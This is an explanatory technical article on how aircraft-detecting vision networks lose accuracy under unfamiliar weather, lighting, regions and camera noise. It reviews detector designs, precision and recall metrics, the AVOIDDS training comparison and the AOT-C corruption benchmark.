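# How aircraft-detecting vision networks fail under new weather, lighting and camera viewpoints

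## What does an aircraft-detecting network do, and what counts as a failure to generalise?

An aircraft detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "aeroplane" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers train it on thousands of labelled images, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts the network's weights until its rectangles agree with those in the labels. The training images come from particular airports, seasons and cameras, but a network in service will also process images from others. Its accuracy often drops when the weather, lighting, background or camera position differs from the training images. Researchers call such a drop a failure to generalise, but a network can also miss aircraft for other reasons.

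### Where the camera sits

In the air-to-air setting, one aircraft, the ownship, carries the camera, and the network must find other air traffic, the intruders. This is for detect-and-avoid, which means noticing other aircraft and staying clear of them without relying on a pilot's eyes. Radar is often too heavy or uses too much power for a small drone, and transponder-based systems miss balloons, rogue drones and any aircraft whose transponder has failed. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) describes a camera system built for detect-and-avoid and flown on a Cessna 182 and on a drone. In one of the paper's images, the intruder is less than 15 pixels wide in a frame of 2448 by 2048 pixels.

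Ground-to-air cameras stand on the ground or on a tower. Some airports run "digital towers", which give controllers camera feeds in place of a window, and a detector can mark the aircraft in those feeds. *Deep4Air* (2020) describes such a system for Changi Airport in Singapore, with the camera 80 metres up. "Ground-to-air" is a loose term here, since airport cameras also film taxiing aircraft.

Overhead cameras, carried on satellites or aeroplanes, mostly photograph parked aircraft. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (Delgado-Rosa, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the detector on a satellite of about 8 kg, which would transmit a few kilobytes of coordinates, scores and times instead of gigabytes of raw images. The number of pixels an aircraft spans depends on the ground sampling distance, the width of ground that one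 pixel covers. Among the datasets reviewed in *FLIGHTSCOPE* (El Ghazouali, Venturini and colleagues, 2024), the Airbus images have pixels of about 50 cm and the Planet images have pixels of 3 metres, so a 40-metre airliner spans about 80 pixels in the first and 13 in the second.

### From pixels to scored boxes

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A convolutional network passes small filters over this grid, layer after layer. Early layers respond to edges and patches of contrast, and later ones to larger patterns such as a wing against the sky. The grid becomes coarser along the way, producing a feature map in which each position summarises a patch of the original image. The stride is the distance between neighbouring positions, measured in pixels of the original image. Detectors differ mainly in how they turn this map into boxes around objects.

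Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, did it in a single pass, which is why YOLO and its successors count as one-stage detectors. Their program scales the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 7-by-7 grid. For every cell the network outputs two candidate boxes, each with a position, a width, a height and a confidence, along with a set of class probabilities. That makes 98 boxes per image, most of them around nothing. Where no object has its centre in the cell, training pushes the confidence towards zero. Elsewhere it pushes the confidence towards the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and the true box, which is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together:

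$$\text{confidence} = \Pr(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU}$$

A low score can therefore mean that an object is unlikely or that the box fits badly. The program then deletes every box that scores below a threshold set by the operator. Finally, non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting any others that overlap it heavily, and repeating the process with the next-highest-scoring box that remains.

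Multi-stage detectors first find regions likely to contain an object, then classify them. In *Faster R-CNN*, Ren, He and colleagues (2015) trained a region proposal network that scores only whether a patch holds an object of any kind. At each position of the feature map, it starts from nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. A typical map has about 2,400 positions, which gives about 21,600 anchors. Around 300 proposals go on to the second stage, which assigns each one a class and corrects its outline. On 2015 hardware, the whole process ran at five images a second, compared with 45 for YOLO.

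*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that uses neither anchors nor the suppression step. DETR feeds the feature map to a transformer, a type of network from language processing in which every position can draw on information from every other. It has a fixed number of learned inputs, called object queries, each of which yields either one box or the answer "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every true object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairing that gives the best overall match. A second box on the same object counts as an error, so the network learns not to produce duplicates. The original DETR was more accurate than Faster R-CNN on large objects but less accurate on small ones, which is a disadvantage for detecting distant aircraft.

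The families have since become more alike. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adopts one-to-one pairing for the YOLO line and does without non-maximum suppression. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) presents a transformer detector that runs in real time and in effect becomes a one-stage detector if the user removes its decoder.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

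Evaluators score a detector by comparing its predicted boxes with the true ones. A common rule accepts a box if its intersection over union (IoU) with a true box is at least 0.5. Under this rule, a small position error matters more for a small target. If an aircraft measures 4 by 4 pixels and the predicted box is the right size but one pixel too far right and one pixel too low, the boxes share 9 pixels and together cover 23. The IoU is therefore 0.39, and the detection fails. The same offset on a box of 100 by 100 pixels gives an IoU of 0.96. Ghosh and colleagues, whose training data include objects of only 4 square pixels, warn that IoU becomes too sensitive at such sizes.

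Once the evaluator has sorted the boxes into correct ones (true positives, TP) and false alarms (false positives, FP), and counted the aircraft without a correct box (false negatives, FN), two ratios follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of reported aircraft that are real, and recall is the share of real aircraft that the detector reports. Here is an example with invented counts for a test set of ten aircraft.

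| Confidence threshold | Correct boxes | False alarms | Missed aircraft | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Nothing about the network changes from row to row. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 recovers four aircraft at the price of nine false alarms. Average precision (AP) condenses the whole trade into one number, the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$:

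$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

If we approximate the curve with one step per row, the area under it is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.50, or about 0.78. The last tenth of recall adds nothing because the network never detects the tenth aircraft. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object classes, several IoU thresholds or both, depending on the paper.

Ghosh and colleagues made a similar trade by adding a second network that checks each detection and rejects probable false alarms. Precision rose from 0.953 to 0.992, while recall fell slightly, from 0.478 to 0.463. False alarms fell from 0.0111 to 0.0018 per image. For a camera that delivers ten images a second, that means one false alarm every 56 seconds instead of every nine. Recall per image also differs from recall per encounter. The system missed more than half of the individual appearances but still caught 96 per cent of encounters,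 because an encounter counted as caught if the system tracked the intruder steadily for three seconds before the aircraft came within 2,000 feet.

AP covers all confidence thresholds, but a detector in service runs at only one, where detectors can rank differently. El Ghazouali and colleagues trained ten detectors on Google Earth images and tested them on a separate collection of aerial airport photographs. YOLOv5 had the highest AP, 0.955, but YOLOv10, with an AP of 0.908, found more of the aircraft (a recall of 0.763 against 0.712). DETR reached an AP of 0.716 and Faster R-CNN 0.671. Two other one-stage detectors, RetinaNet and SSD, reached 0.821 and 0.628, so a detector's family alone is a poor guide to its AP. DETR may have been at a disadvantage because it needs unusually long training, as Carion and colleagues point out, and here it was trained from scratch on roughly 1,500 images.

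### Error in training, in testing and in service

Write $f$ for the detector, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true boxes and $\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the predicted boxes depart from the true ones. The training error is the average loss over the training images. The test error is the average loss over images that the engineers held back. Both sets usually come from the same source, a probability distribution $P$ over images and labels, and the test error then estimates the expected loss under $P$. In service the images come from another distribution, $Q$:

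$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Distribution shift means that $P$ and $Q$ differ. A test error well above the training error suggests overfitting, meaning that the network has memorised its training images. A network with similar training and test errors can still have an $R_Q$ far above its $R_P$. *Deep4Air* shows how hard $R_Q$ can be to measure. Its 14,184 training images and 14,414 test images come from one airport simulator with the same properties, so the test score estimates only $R_P$. The project also obtained real footage from an airport in Houston, but only 30 minutes of it, with no radar record to check detections against.

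Benchmarks can also hide the gap. Robinson and colleagues report that detectors tuned to COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, generalise poorly to datasets with different numbers of objects, classes and images, and they give YOLOv8 as an example. This evidence is indirect because the comparison is not about aircraft.

It helps to split the expected loss by condition. Let $c$ stand for a condition such as "dusk, low cloud, over a city", and $R_c(f)$ for the expected loss within it. If images within a condition look the same in training and in service, then

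$$R_P(f) = \sum_c P(c)\,R_c(f), \qquad R_Q(f) = \sum_c Q(c)\,R_c(f)$$

The detector can thus get worse on average without any change in its behaviour, merely because hard conditions become more common.

### Absent, rare and uninformative conditions

A condition is absent when $P(c)=0$ but $Q(c)>0$, as when a team trains on summer images and then flies over snow. Training has put no constraint on the network's output for snowy images. A test set from the same source has no snowy images either, so testing on it does not measure the weakness.

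A condition is rare when $P(c)$ is small but above zero. In *TartanAviation* (2024), a dataset of traffic around airports, 56.4 per cent of the images have no cloud and 5.6 per cent have cloud below 2,000 feet. In the Airborne Object Tracking dataset, the flight recordings on which Ghosh's team trained, 5 per cent of the sequences have poor visibility. Because training minimises an average, a condition with a weight of 5 per cent has little influence on the result. Machine-learning researchers call the problem of absent conditions domain generalisation and the problem of rare ones subpopulation shift. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of simulated encounters, takes both terms from earlier work.

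Detectors fail on rare object types in the same way. In the satellite images that Delgado-Rosa and colleagues used, military aircraft outnumber helicopters four to one. With only conventional augmentation (altered copies of existing images), their detector reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.683 on helicopters. Adding synthetic helicopter images to the training set raised it to 0.811. The improvement suggests that the pixels already held enough information to detect helicopters more accurately.

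Sometimes they do not. Thick fog can erase an aircraft from the image, and a distant one can fade into sensor noise. Let $R_c^*$ be the lowest expected loss that any detector could reach in condition $c$. Then

$$R_c(f) = R_c^* + \big(R_c(f) - R_c^*\big)$$

and only the part in brackets can be a failure to generalise. More or better training images can shrink it. Lowering $R_c^*$ takes different input, such as a longer lens, an infrared camera or radar. A sequence of images may also be enough, since movement can reveal what a single frame does not, and AirTrack aligns successive frames for this reason.

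A test result does not give $R_c^*$ directly. If the network misses an aircraft but a person or another detector finds it in the same image, the image contained enough information to detect it. If everyone misses it, the image may or may not have contained enough. Without the second network, AirTrack's recall was 0.63 for intruders above the horizon and 0.38 for those below it, at the same precision of 0.94. Only 19 per cent of the targets in its training data lie below the horizon, and ground clutter makes those targets harder to pick out. The lower recall could come from the scarcity of training examples, the difficulty of the images, or both, and these two scores are not enough to tell which.

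The network's design can make this distinction even harder to draw. Jocher and colleagues describe a common training rule for YOLO detectors that assigns an object only to feature-map positions inside its box. An aircraft smaller than the stride may contain no such position, in which case it contributes nothing to training, even though it is in the dataset and its pixels may well be informative. Their remedy is a rule that guarantees small objects some positions.

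### Why a good average is not enough

Collecting more images helps, but the number of possible combinations of conditions grows faster than any collection. Smyers and colleagues varied only cloud, region, time of day and aircraft type, with a few values for each, which gave 288 combinations. Ten factors with five values each would give nearly 9.8 million. *AutoODD* (2025), a study of automated failure search, notes that a detector can have faults that appear only when particular weather, season and background coincide. Image counts also overstate how many conditions a dataset covers. *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course* (2021) contains 55,521 images of an aircraft approaching a camera on the ground, but they come from only 15 sequences, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

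A slice is the part of a test set that shares one condition, and a small slice has little effect on the overall score. Suppose, with invented recall figures, that a detector finds 95 per cent of aircraft in good or medium visibility and 30 per cent in poor visibility. If 5 per cent of the test aircraft appear in poor visibility, the overall recall is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 92 per cent. On a coast where haze causes poor visibility for half the aircraft, the same detector would find only 62.5 per cent.

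Scoring each slice separately exposes such a weakness if the slice is large enough. With 30 independent test cases, a detector that fails one time in ten has a 4 per cent chance of showing no failures. Each further condition used to divide the test set leaves fewer cases in each slice.

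## What happens when a detector meets light, weather and places missing from its training images?

The most direct evidence comes from AVOIDDS, the benchmark of simulated encounters. Smyers and colleagues trained the same detector twice, once on images from many conditions and once on images from a few, and scored both networks on each slice of the data. The second network had a lower mAP in every slice. It still found most aircraft when the place or weather was not in its training images, but it produced more false alarms. It also had far fewer training images, so the missing conditions may not explain the whole difference.

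### Two networks, one test set

The images come from X-Plane 11, a commercial flight simulator. A program placed an intruder at random in the ownship's field of view, rendered the scene and calculated the bounding box from the known positions of the aircraft and camera, so nobody had to draw boxes by hand. The 72,000 images are divided equally among six cloud types, four regions and three aircraft types. The regions surround airports at Palo Alto, California; Reno, Nevada; Boston, Massachusetts; and Oshkosh, Wisconsin. The aircraft are a Cessna Skyhawk, a King Air C90 and a much larger Boeing 737-800. The time of day varies at random between 08:00 and 17:00, but the date is always 1 January.

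Smyers and colleagues kept 7,200 images for testing and trained a broad network, which they call the "baseline", on the other 64,800. They trained a narrow network, which they call the "alternative", on 6,944 images from around Palo Alto, all between 08:00 and 15:00 with a clear sky, high cirrus or scattered clouds. Both networks are YOLOv8s, a one-stage detector with 11.2 million adjustable weights, and went through their training images 100 times with the library's default settings. Training took 73 hours for the broad network and 6.5 hours for the narrow one.

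| Test slice | In the narrow training set? | Broad mAP | Narrow mAP | Loss | Narrow precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | partly | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.102 | 0.884 |
| Clear | yes | 0.856 | 0.687 | 0.169 | 0.818 |
| High cirrus | yes | 0.900 | 0.827 | 0.073 | 0.943 |
| Scattered cloud | yes | 0.887 | 0.841 | 0.046 | 0.952 |
| Broken cloud | no | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 | 0.934 |
| Overcast | no | 0.882 | 0.747 | 0.135 | 0.857 |
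| Stratus | no | 0.783 | 0.684 | 0.099 | 0.829 |
| Palo Alto | yes | 0.900 | 0.865 | 0.035 | 0.984 |
| Boston | no | 0.885 | 0.722 | 0.163 | 0.819 |
| Oshkosh | no | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.041 | 0.912 |
| Reno | no | 0.865 | 0.719 | 0.146 | 0.849 |
| Morning (08:00–10:00) | yes | 0.872 | 0.785 | 0.087 | 0.929 |
| Midday (10:00–13:00) | yes | 0.866 | 0.799 | 0.067 | 0.923 |
| Afternoon (13:00–15:00) | yes | 0.878 | 0.831 | 0.047 | 0.937 |
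| Late afternoon (15:00–17:00) | no | 0.846 | 0.657 | 0.189 | 0.767 |

The broad network's precision was at least 0.991 in every slice. Its mAP varied more, even between slices with equal shares of the training set. The mAP was 0.983 on the Boeing and 0.750 on the Cessna, a gap Smyers and colleagues attribute to the Boeing's size. Both networks also did worse at longer range.

### False alarms rather than misses

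Overall, the narrow network had lower precision than the broad one (0.884 against 0.997) but higher recall (0.928 against 0.907). Each of the 7,200 test images contains one intruder, so these rates mean the broad network missed about 670 aircraft and raised about 20 false alarms. The narrow network missed about 520 and raised about 880.

The network trained on the narrow set had higher recall in every cloud, region and time slice, including the unfamiliar ones. In stratus, a low grey layer of cloud absent from its training images, it found 91.2 per cent of the aircraft, compared with 84.6 per cent for the broad network. An engineer who measured only recall would have concluded that the narrow training set was better.

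That conclusion would be premature, because the two networks may have run at different confidence thresholds. The current evaluation code from Ultralytics, which publishes YOLOv8, reports precision and recall at whichever threshold gives a network its highest F1 score. Smyers and colleagues do not state which thresholds they used. If the narrow network ran at a lower threshold, that alone would have raised both its recall and its false alarms. It would be fairer to compare recall at the same number of false alarms per image. The mAP figures avoid this problem, and they are higher for the broad network everywhere. The narrow network is therefore clearly worse, but it is less certain how its errors divide between misses and false alarms.

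Smyers and colleagues also do not specify which version of mAP they report. The Ultralytics code can compute it at an IoU of 0.5 or as an average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. With a precision of 0.997 at a recall of 0.907, the broad network should score at least 0.90 at 0.5. The published 0.866 is lower, so it is probably the average, which includes stricter thresholds. If so, some of the narrow network's drop in mAP may come from boxes that fit the aircraft less closely.

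### Place and hour mattered more than cloud

The narrow network lost nearly the same amount on the three cloud types in its training set (0.096 on average) as on the three missing from it (0.099). Familiarity with the place mattered more, with a loss of 0.035 at Palo Alto and an average of 0.117 elsewhere. The network lost 0.189 in late afternoon and an average of 0.067 in the earlier periods of the day.

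The narrow network's drop on the late-afternoon images was largely a failure to generalise. Some of those images show dusk, when an aircraft can be too dark to see, but the broad network scored 0.846 on the same images, only 0.02 below its overall mAP. Most of the images therefore held enough information to detect the aircraft.

But the slices overlap, which complicates the comparison with cloud. Three quarters of the images in each cloud slice come from regions outside the narrow training set, and only about a fifth of the clear-sky images show Palo Alto before 15:00. Cloud could matter more in regions the detector was trained on than these averages suggest.

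The late-afternoon slice is mixed in the same way. The published ratios imply that it contains about 440 of the narrow network's false alarms, half the total, though it has only 22 per cent of the images. The entire Palo Alto slice, which includes some late-afternoon images, had fewer than 30. If the threshold was the same in both slices, nearly all the late-afternoon false alarms came from Boston, Reno and Oshkosh, and late light seems to have done little harm over Palo Alto.

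One reason may be that 16:30 is darker in some of these places than in others. On 1 January the sun sets at about 17:00 in Palo Alto, but at about 16:20 in Boston and Oshkosh. Unfamiliar ground and unfamiliar light may also be worse together than either alone. Oshkosh complicates both explanations, because it gets dark as early as Boston and was also absent from the narrow training set, yet the loss there was only 0.041. Scores for each combination of region and hour would help to settle this, but Smyers and colleagues report scores for only one condition at a time.

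### Why was clear weather hard?

Both networks did worse in clear weather than under any cloud type except stratus. Smyers and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that the intruder may blend into the terrain in completely clear air, or that an aircraft may stand out more against the paler background of clouds.

They did not test either idea, but a test would be fairly simple because the dataset records the positions of both aircraft. Researchers could sort the clear-sky images by whether the intruder appears against the ground or the sky. If camouflage against the terrain is the cause, aircraft should be harder to detect only against the ground. If the lack of pale cloud is the cause, they should also be harder to detect against a blue sky.

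Both explanations concern aircraft that are hard to see, so they fit misses better than false alarms. The broad network missed slightly more aircraft in clear weather, with a recall of 0.905 against at least 0.920 under every cloud type except stratus. The narrow network had a low mAP in clear weather and a precision of 0.818, though its recall was still 0.918. Perhaps clear air exposed more of the ground at Boston and Reno, and the narrow network mistook unfamiliar features for aircraft. This would also explain why it lost more in clear weather than under any other sky, even though it had trained on clear images. Checking where the false alarms occurred would test this explanation.

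### More images or more kinds of images?

Smyers and colleagues conclude that training datasets should be comprehensive. Their results fit that advice, but the two networks differed in more than the range of conditions in their training images. The network trained on the narrower dataset had about a ninth as many images. Because both networks made 100 passes through their data, it also received roughly a ninth as many weight updates, if the batches were the same size. Either difference could lower its score, even if its training images had covered every condition.

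The loss was 0.035 at Palo Alto and 0.163 at Boston, which is some evidence that coverage contributed. If the shortage of images were the only cause, the losses would probably be more similar everywhere. But a small training set may do more damage where the background is more complicated, so the pattern is not decisive.

The published figure of 6,944 images probably includes some from the test set. Given how the conditions divide, about 6,300 images in the training set should meet the narrow criteria, and about 7,000 in the whole dataset, which is much closer to the published figure. Smyers and colleagues may have left the test images out when they trained the narrow network. If they did not, the Palo Alto score is too favourable, because about 700 of the 1,800 test images there meet the criteria.

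Separating quantity from coverage would take two further networks:

| Training conditions | 6,944 images | 64,800 images |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto, light cloud, before 15:00 | existing narrow network, mAP 0.764 | new network |
| All regions, clouds and hours | new network | existing broad network, mAP 0.866 |

The new network at the lower left is the cheaper one to make, since its images can be a random sample of the existing training set. Write $M(n, C)$ for the mAP of a network trained on $n$ images with coverage $C$. The total loss then splits into two parts:

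$$\underbrace{M(64{,}800,\text{all}) - M(6{,}944,\text{narrow})}_{0.102} = \underbrace{M(64{,}800,\text{all}) - M(6{,}944,\text{all})}_{\text{quantity}} + \underbrace{M(6{,}944,\text{all}) - M(6{,}944,\text{narrow})}_{\text{coverage}}$$

If the new network scored 0.85, coverage would account for most of the loss, whereas a score of 0.78 would suggest that the number of training images does. Training the network at the upper right requires new images, which the published generation code can render. Testing it would show whether more pictures of Palo Alto eventually improve detection over Boston or only over Palo Alto.

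All four networks should receive the same number of weight updates, and each should be trained several times from different random starting weights. Smyers and colleagues report only one network of each kind, so it is unclear how much of a 0.02 gap might be due to chance. The test set should also be new, and larger than the current one, which has only about 25 images for each of the 288 combinations of conditions.

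Another set of networks could train on everything except one region, one cloud type or one part of the day, with the number of images held constant. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha et al., 2026) uses a similar leave-one-out design for runway detection, so its evidence about aircraft detection is indirect. It compares training on one image source, all but one, and all of them, using images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators.

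### What later studies add

Two later studies trained networks on AVOIDDS, but neither separated the effect of the number of training images from that of the conditions they cover. In *Aircraft Detection*, Raza, Stansbury and Gharami (2026) trained DETR, YOLOv9 and YOLOv11 on the dataset and reported overall mAPs of 0.942, 0.891 and 0.885. They reported no scores by condition and no network trained on a restricted set. The 0.866 from 2023 was probably calculated under a different overlap rule, so these higher mAPs may not show an improvement. Averaged over the stricter IoU thresholds, YOLOv9 scored 0.633 and YOLOv11 0.643. Both also had lower precision and recall than the original broad network.

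In *Aircraft Pilot Assistance System*, Tomiło (2025) trained a detector on AVOIDDS and photographs of aircraft from COCO, then tested it on real flights. In a recording of one light aircraft made from another, the detector found the target in 79.8 per cent of frames and missed it in 139. Adding a tracking program, which predicts where an aircraft will appear next, raised the figure to 100 per cent. All the networks Tomiło compared were trained on the same mixture of images, so the contribution of the simulated AVOIDDS images is unknown. At 25 frames a second, the recording also lasts less than half a minute, which is too short to cover much variety in weather or light.

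*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* varies the amount of training data and the variety of fog separately. This comes closer to the missing experiment, but the study covers road driving, so it is indirect evidence for aircraft.

The 2026 study added artificial fog to street scenes from Waymo, the robotaxi company, and trained two types of detector on them. More images helped in every setting, but varying the fog made up for having fewer. Detectors trained on three quarters of the images, with visibility ranging from 50 to 300 metres, were about as accurate as those trained on the full set with visibility fixed at 150 metres.

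Training on more varied images can also lower accuracy. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) compares driving networks trained in one, two or three environments. Adding a second environment raised accuracy in an unseen urban condition from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent. In another condition, accuracy fell from 99.1 per cent with one environment to 94.1 per cent with three. The paper attributes such losses to the network's limited capacity when fitting several distributions at once. The broad AVOIDDS network shows no comparable loss in mAP, since it scored higher than the narrow one even at Palo Alto.

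## Which effects of weather, light and camera do the most damage?

In tests with artificially degraded images of aircraft, sensor noise, darkness and blur lowered accuracy more than fog or rain did. But the fog in the main air-to-air test was mild. In thicker artificial fog, detectors missed nearly all the small drones they had found in clear air.

### How haze and darkness hide an aircraft

Haze scatters some of the light travelling from an aircraft to the camera, and also scatters daylight from elsewhere into the lens. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, use the standard formula for the brightness $I$ of a pixel in haze:

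$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

Here $J$ is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the haze, $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ measures how strongly the air scatters light. If the sky behind the aircraft is about as bright as the haze, subtracting $A$ from both sides gives $I - A = (J - A)\,e^{-\beta d}$. The contrast $C$, the difference in brightness between aircraft and sky as a fraction of the sky's brightness, therefore shrinks exponentially with distance:

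$$C(d) = C_0\,e^{-\beta d}$$

Meteorologists define visibility $V$ as roughly the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, so $\beta \approx 3/V$. When visibility is 5 km, an aircraft 2 km away keeps $e^{-1.2}$, or 30 per cent, of its contrast, and one 4 km away keeps 9 per cent. An aircraft that would be 40 grey levels darker than the sky in clear air, on a scale from 0 to 255, is then only 12 levels darker at 2 km and less than 4 levels darker at 4 km.

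Whether 4 levels are enough depends on the noise. Light arrives as separate photons, and a pixel that collects $N$ photons on average varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next. The camera's electronics add a further random error, $\sigma$. For a single pixel of the aircraft, the ratio of signal to noise is about

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{|C|\,N}{\sqrt{N + \sigma^2}}$$

If the contrast is 3 per cent and $\sigma$ is ignored, then with 10,000 photons per pixel the aircraft differs from the sky by 300 photons and the noise is 100. With 100 photons per pixel, as might happen at dusk, the difference is 3 and the noise is 10. Raising the camera's ISO setting brightens the picture but amplifies the photon noise along with the aircraft. Averaging over $k$ pixels improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, which helps much more with an aircraft 30 pixels wide than with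 one 3 pixels wide.

### Dark dot, pale dot or flashing light

The starting contrast $C_0$ also varies and can be negative or positive. In *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course*, the same light aircraft flew towards the same camera 15 times over two days. It appeared bright in 11 sequences, all under a clear sky. It appeared dark in two, changed between dark and bright in one, and flashed among haze and cloud near the horizon in another. On the second day it looked dark at 10:57 but bright in recordings made five minutes earlier and seven minutes later.

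Reflected sunlight or the aircraft's own lights can make it brighter than the sky. In some recordings, the landing lights come into view while haze or cloud still hides the rest of the aircraft. In one cloudy sequence, the dark aircraft resembles the clouds next to it.

A detector trained mostly on dark silhouettes may therefore miss the same aircraft when it is bright. An aircraft that changes from dark to bright also briefly has almost no contrast, and a single frame taken then may not show it at all. The dataset's benchmark program uses hand-designed filters, and because the standard filter detects only dark spots, the project replaced it with one that detects both dark and bright spots.

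### Eight detectors and seven corruptions

Amazon's *Airborne Object Tracking Dataset* (AOT) contains 4,943 flight sequences of about two minutes each, with more than 5.9 million greyscale images and 3.3 million labelled objects. Two aircraft with cameras and GPS flew planned encounters, and the recordings also include passing traffic. According to AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, a competition that used the dataset, half of the distances to the planned aircraft lie between 600 and 2,000 metres. Visibility is good in 69 per cent of the sequences and medium in 26 per cent. All the flights took place in good daylight, so the dataset cannot show how a detector performs at dusk or at night. Only 5 per cent of the sequences have a backlit aircraft, sun flare or overexposure.

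Arsenos, Karampinis and colleagues (2024), in *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection*, added artificial degradation to the AOT test images to make a benchmark called AOT-C. It has seven corruptions, each at four levels of severity:

- Fog and rain come from programs that simulate weather.
- Low light darkens the image and adds photon and electronic noise.
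- ISO noise adds both kinds of noise without the darkening.
- Colour quantisation reduces the number of brightness levels.
- Far-focus and near-focus blur imitate a lens focused at the wrong distance.

The researchers trained eight detectors on clean AOT images. These included YOLOX (a one-stage detector), CenterNet2 (a two-stage detector) and DiffusionDet, which starts from random boxes and refines them in steps. The table gives average precision (AP) from 0 to 100, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Each score on corrupted images is an average over the four severity levels, and the last row averages the detectors.

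| Detector | Clean | Fog | Rain | Low light | Colour quantisation | ISO noise | Far focus | Near focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 64.2 | 49.4 | 49.8 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 44.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 53.8 | 33.4 | 41.2 | 18.3 | 50.2 | 36.3 |
| YOLOX | 69.3 | 65.5 | 64.3 | 38.4 | 42.3 | 20.2 | 51.6 | 37.9 |
| RetinaNet | 35.7 | 32.0 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 19.8 | 4.9 | 25.0 | 16.1 |
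| Faster R-CNN | 52.9 | 49.4 | 49.9 | 21.0 | 35.0 | 8.2 | 38.4 | 24.9 |
| DiffusionDet | 63.8 | 62.5 | 61.1 | 24.0 | 38.9 | 9.3 | 48.3 | 32.8 |
| DETR | 58.7 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 22.5 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 38.7 | 22.3 |
| CenterNet2 | 66.2 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 10.8 | 44.4 | 32.8 |
| Mean | 58.5 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 29.1 | 34.2 | 13.8 | 44.4 | 31.0 |

Fog and rain lowered average precision (AP) by less than 5 points on average, while ISO noise lowered it by about 45. YOLOX's AP fell from 69.3 to 38.4 in low light, and DETR's fell from 58.7 to 6.3 under ISO noise. According to the published totals, mean AP dropped from 58.5 on clean images to 35.7 on corrupted ones.

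The published averages do not quite match the individual scores. The paper gives YOLOv5's average under corruption as 53.5 in its tables and 51.4 in its text, while the seven scores above average 52.1. The gap is larger for DiffusionDet, whose scores average 39.6 against a published 35.7. Recalculating all eight averages raises the overall mean to 37.3. YOLOv5 ranks first and RetinaNet last with either set of averages.

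Most of the large losses are plausible for targets this small and faint. If blur spreads an aircraft of 4 by 4 pixels over 12 by 12, only a ninth of its contrast remains. Near-focus blur probably did more harm than far-focus blur because a lens focused close to the camera blurs distant objects. If colour quantisation leaves 16 brightness levels, each covers 16 of the original ones, so an aircraft 12 levels darker than the sky can end up with the same value as the sky. The low-light result is harder to interpret because the corruption combines darkness with noise, and the noise may account for much of the damage.

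### Mild fog and thick fog

The fog result is surprising, since fog can easily hide other traffic from a pilot. YOLOv5 even scored slightly higher with fog than without it. This is probably mainly because Arsenos and colleagues designed the corruptions to leave the aircraft visible at every severity. That is sensible in a test of generalisation, but it leaves out fog thick enough to hide the aircraft, which is when fog matters most.

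Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km. At exactly 1 km, an aircraft 600 metres away keeps 17 per cent of its contrast, and one 2 km away keeps about 0.25 per cent. An initial difference of 40 grey levels between the aircraft and its background would shrink to about 7 at 600 metres and 0.1 at 2 km, and an 8-bit image cannot record a difference of 0.1. Real fog would therefore hide the aircraft in many AOT encounters, whereas the artificial fog is more like haze.

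Mild fog also leaves the shape of the aircraft intact, because at a given distance it reduces every difference in brightness by the same factor. Noise changes each pixel independently and can break up the outline of a small target. This may be why the detectors coped with mild fog but not with noise.

Even thin fog can sharply reduce detection accuracy, and thicker fog can bring it close to zero. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a YOLOv5 detector on clear images only, then tested it on videos of small drones filmed from the ground, with ten densities of fog added. Their evidence about aeroplanes is therefore indirect. The detector's mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, fell from 0.567 in clear air to 0.373 in the thinnest fog and 0.022 in the thickest. About 70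 per cent of the total loss had occurred by the third density, when recall had dropped from 0.919 to 0.382. Comparing only clear air with thick fog would not show how early the decline begins.

Arsenos and colleagues also tested a YOLOv5 model, and fog did not lower its AP. Fog density probably explains more of the contrast than the choice of detector, although the targets and cameras differed too.

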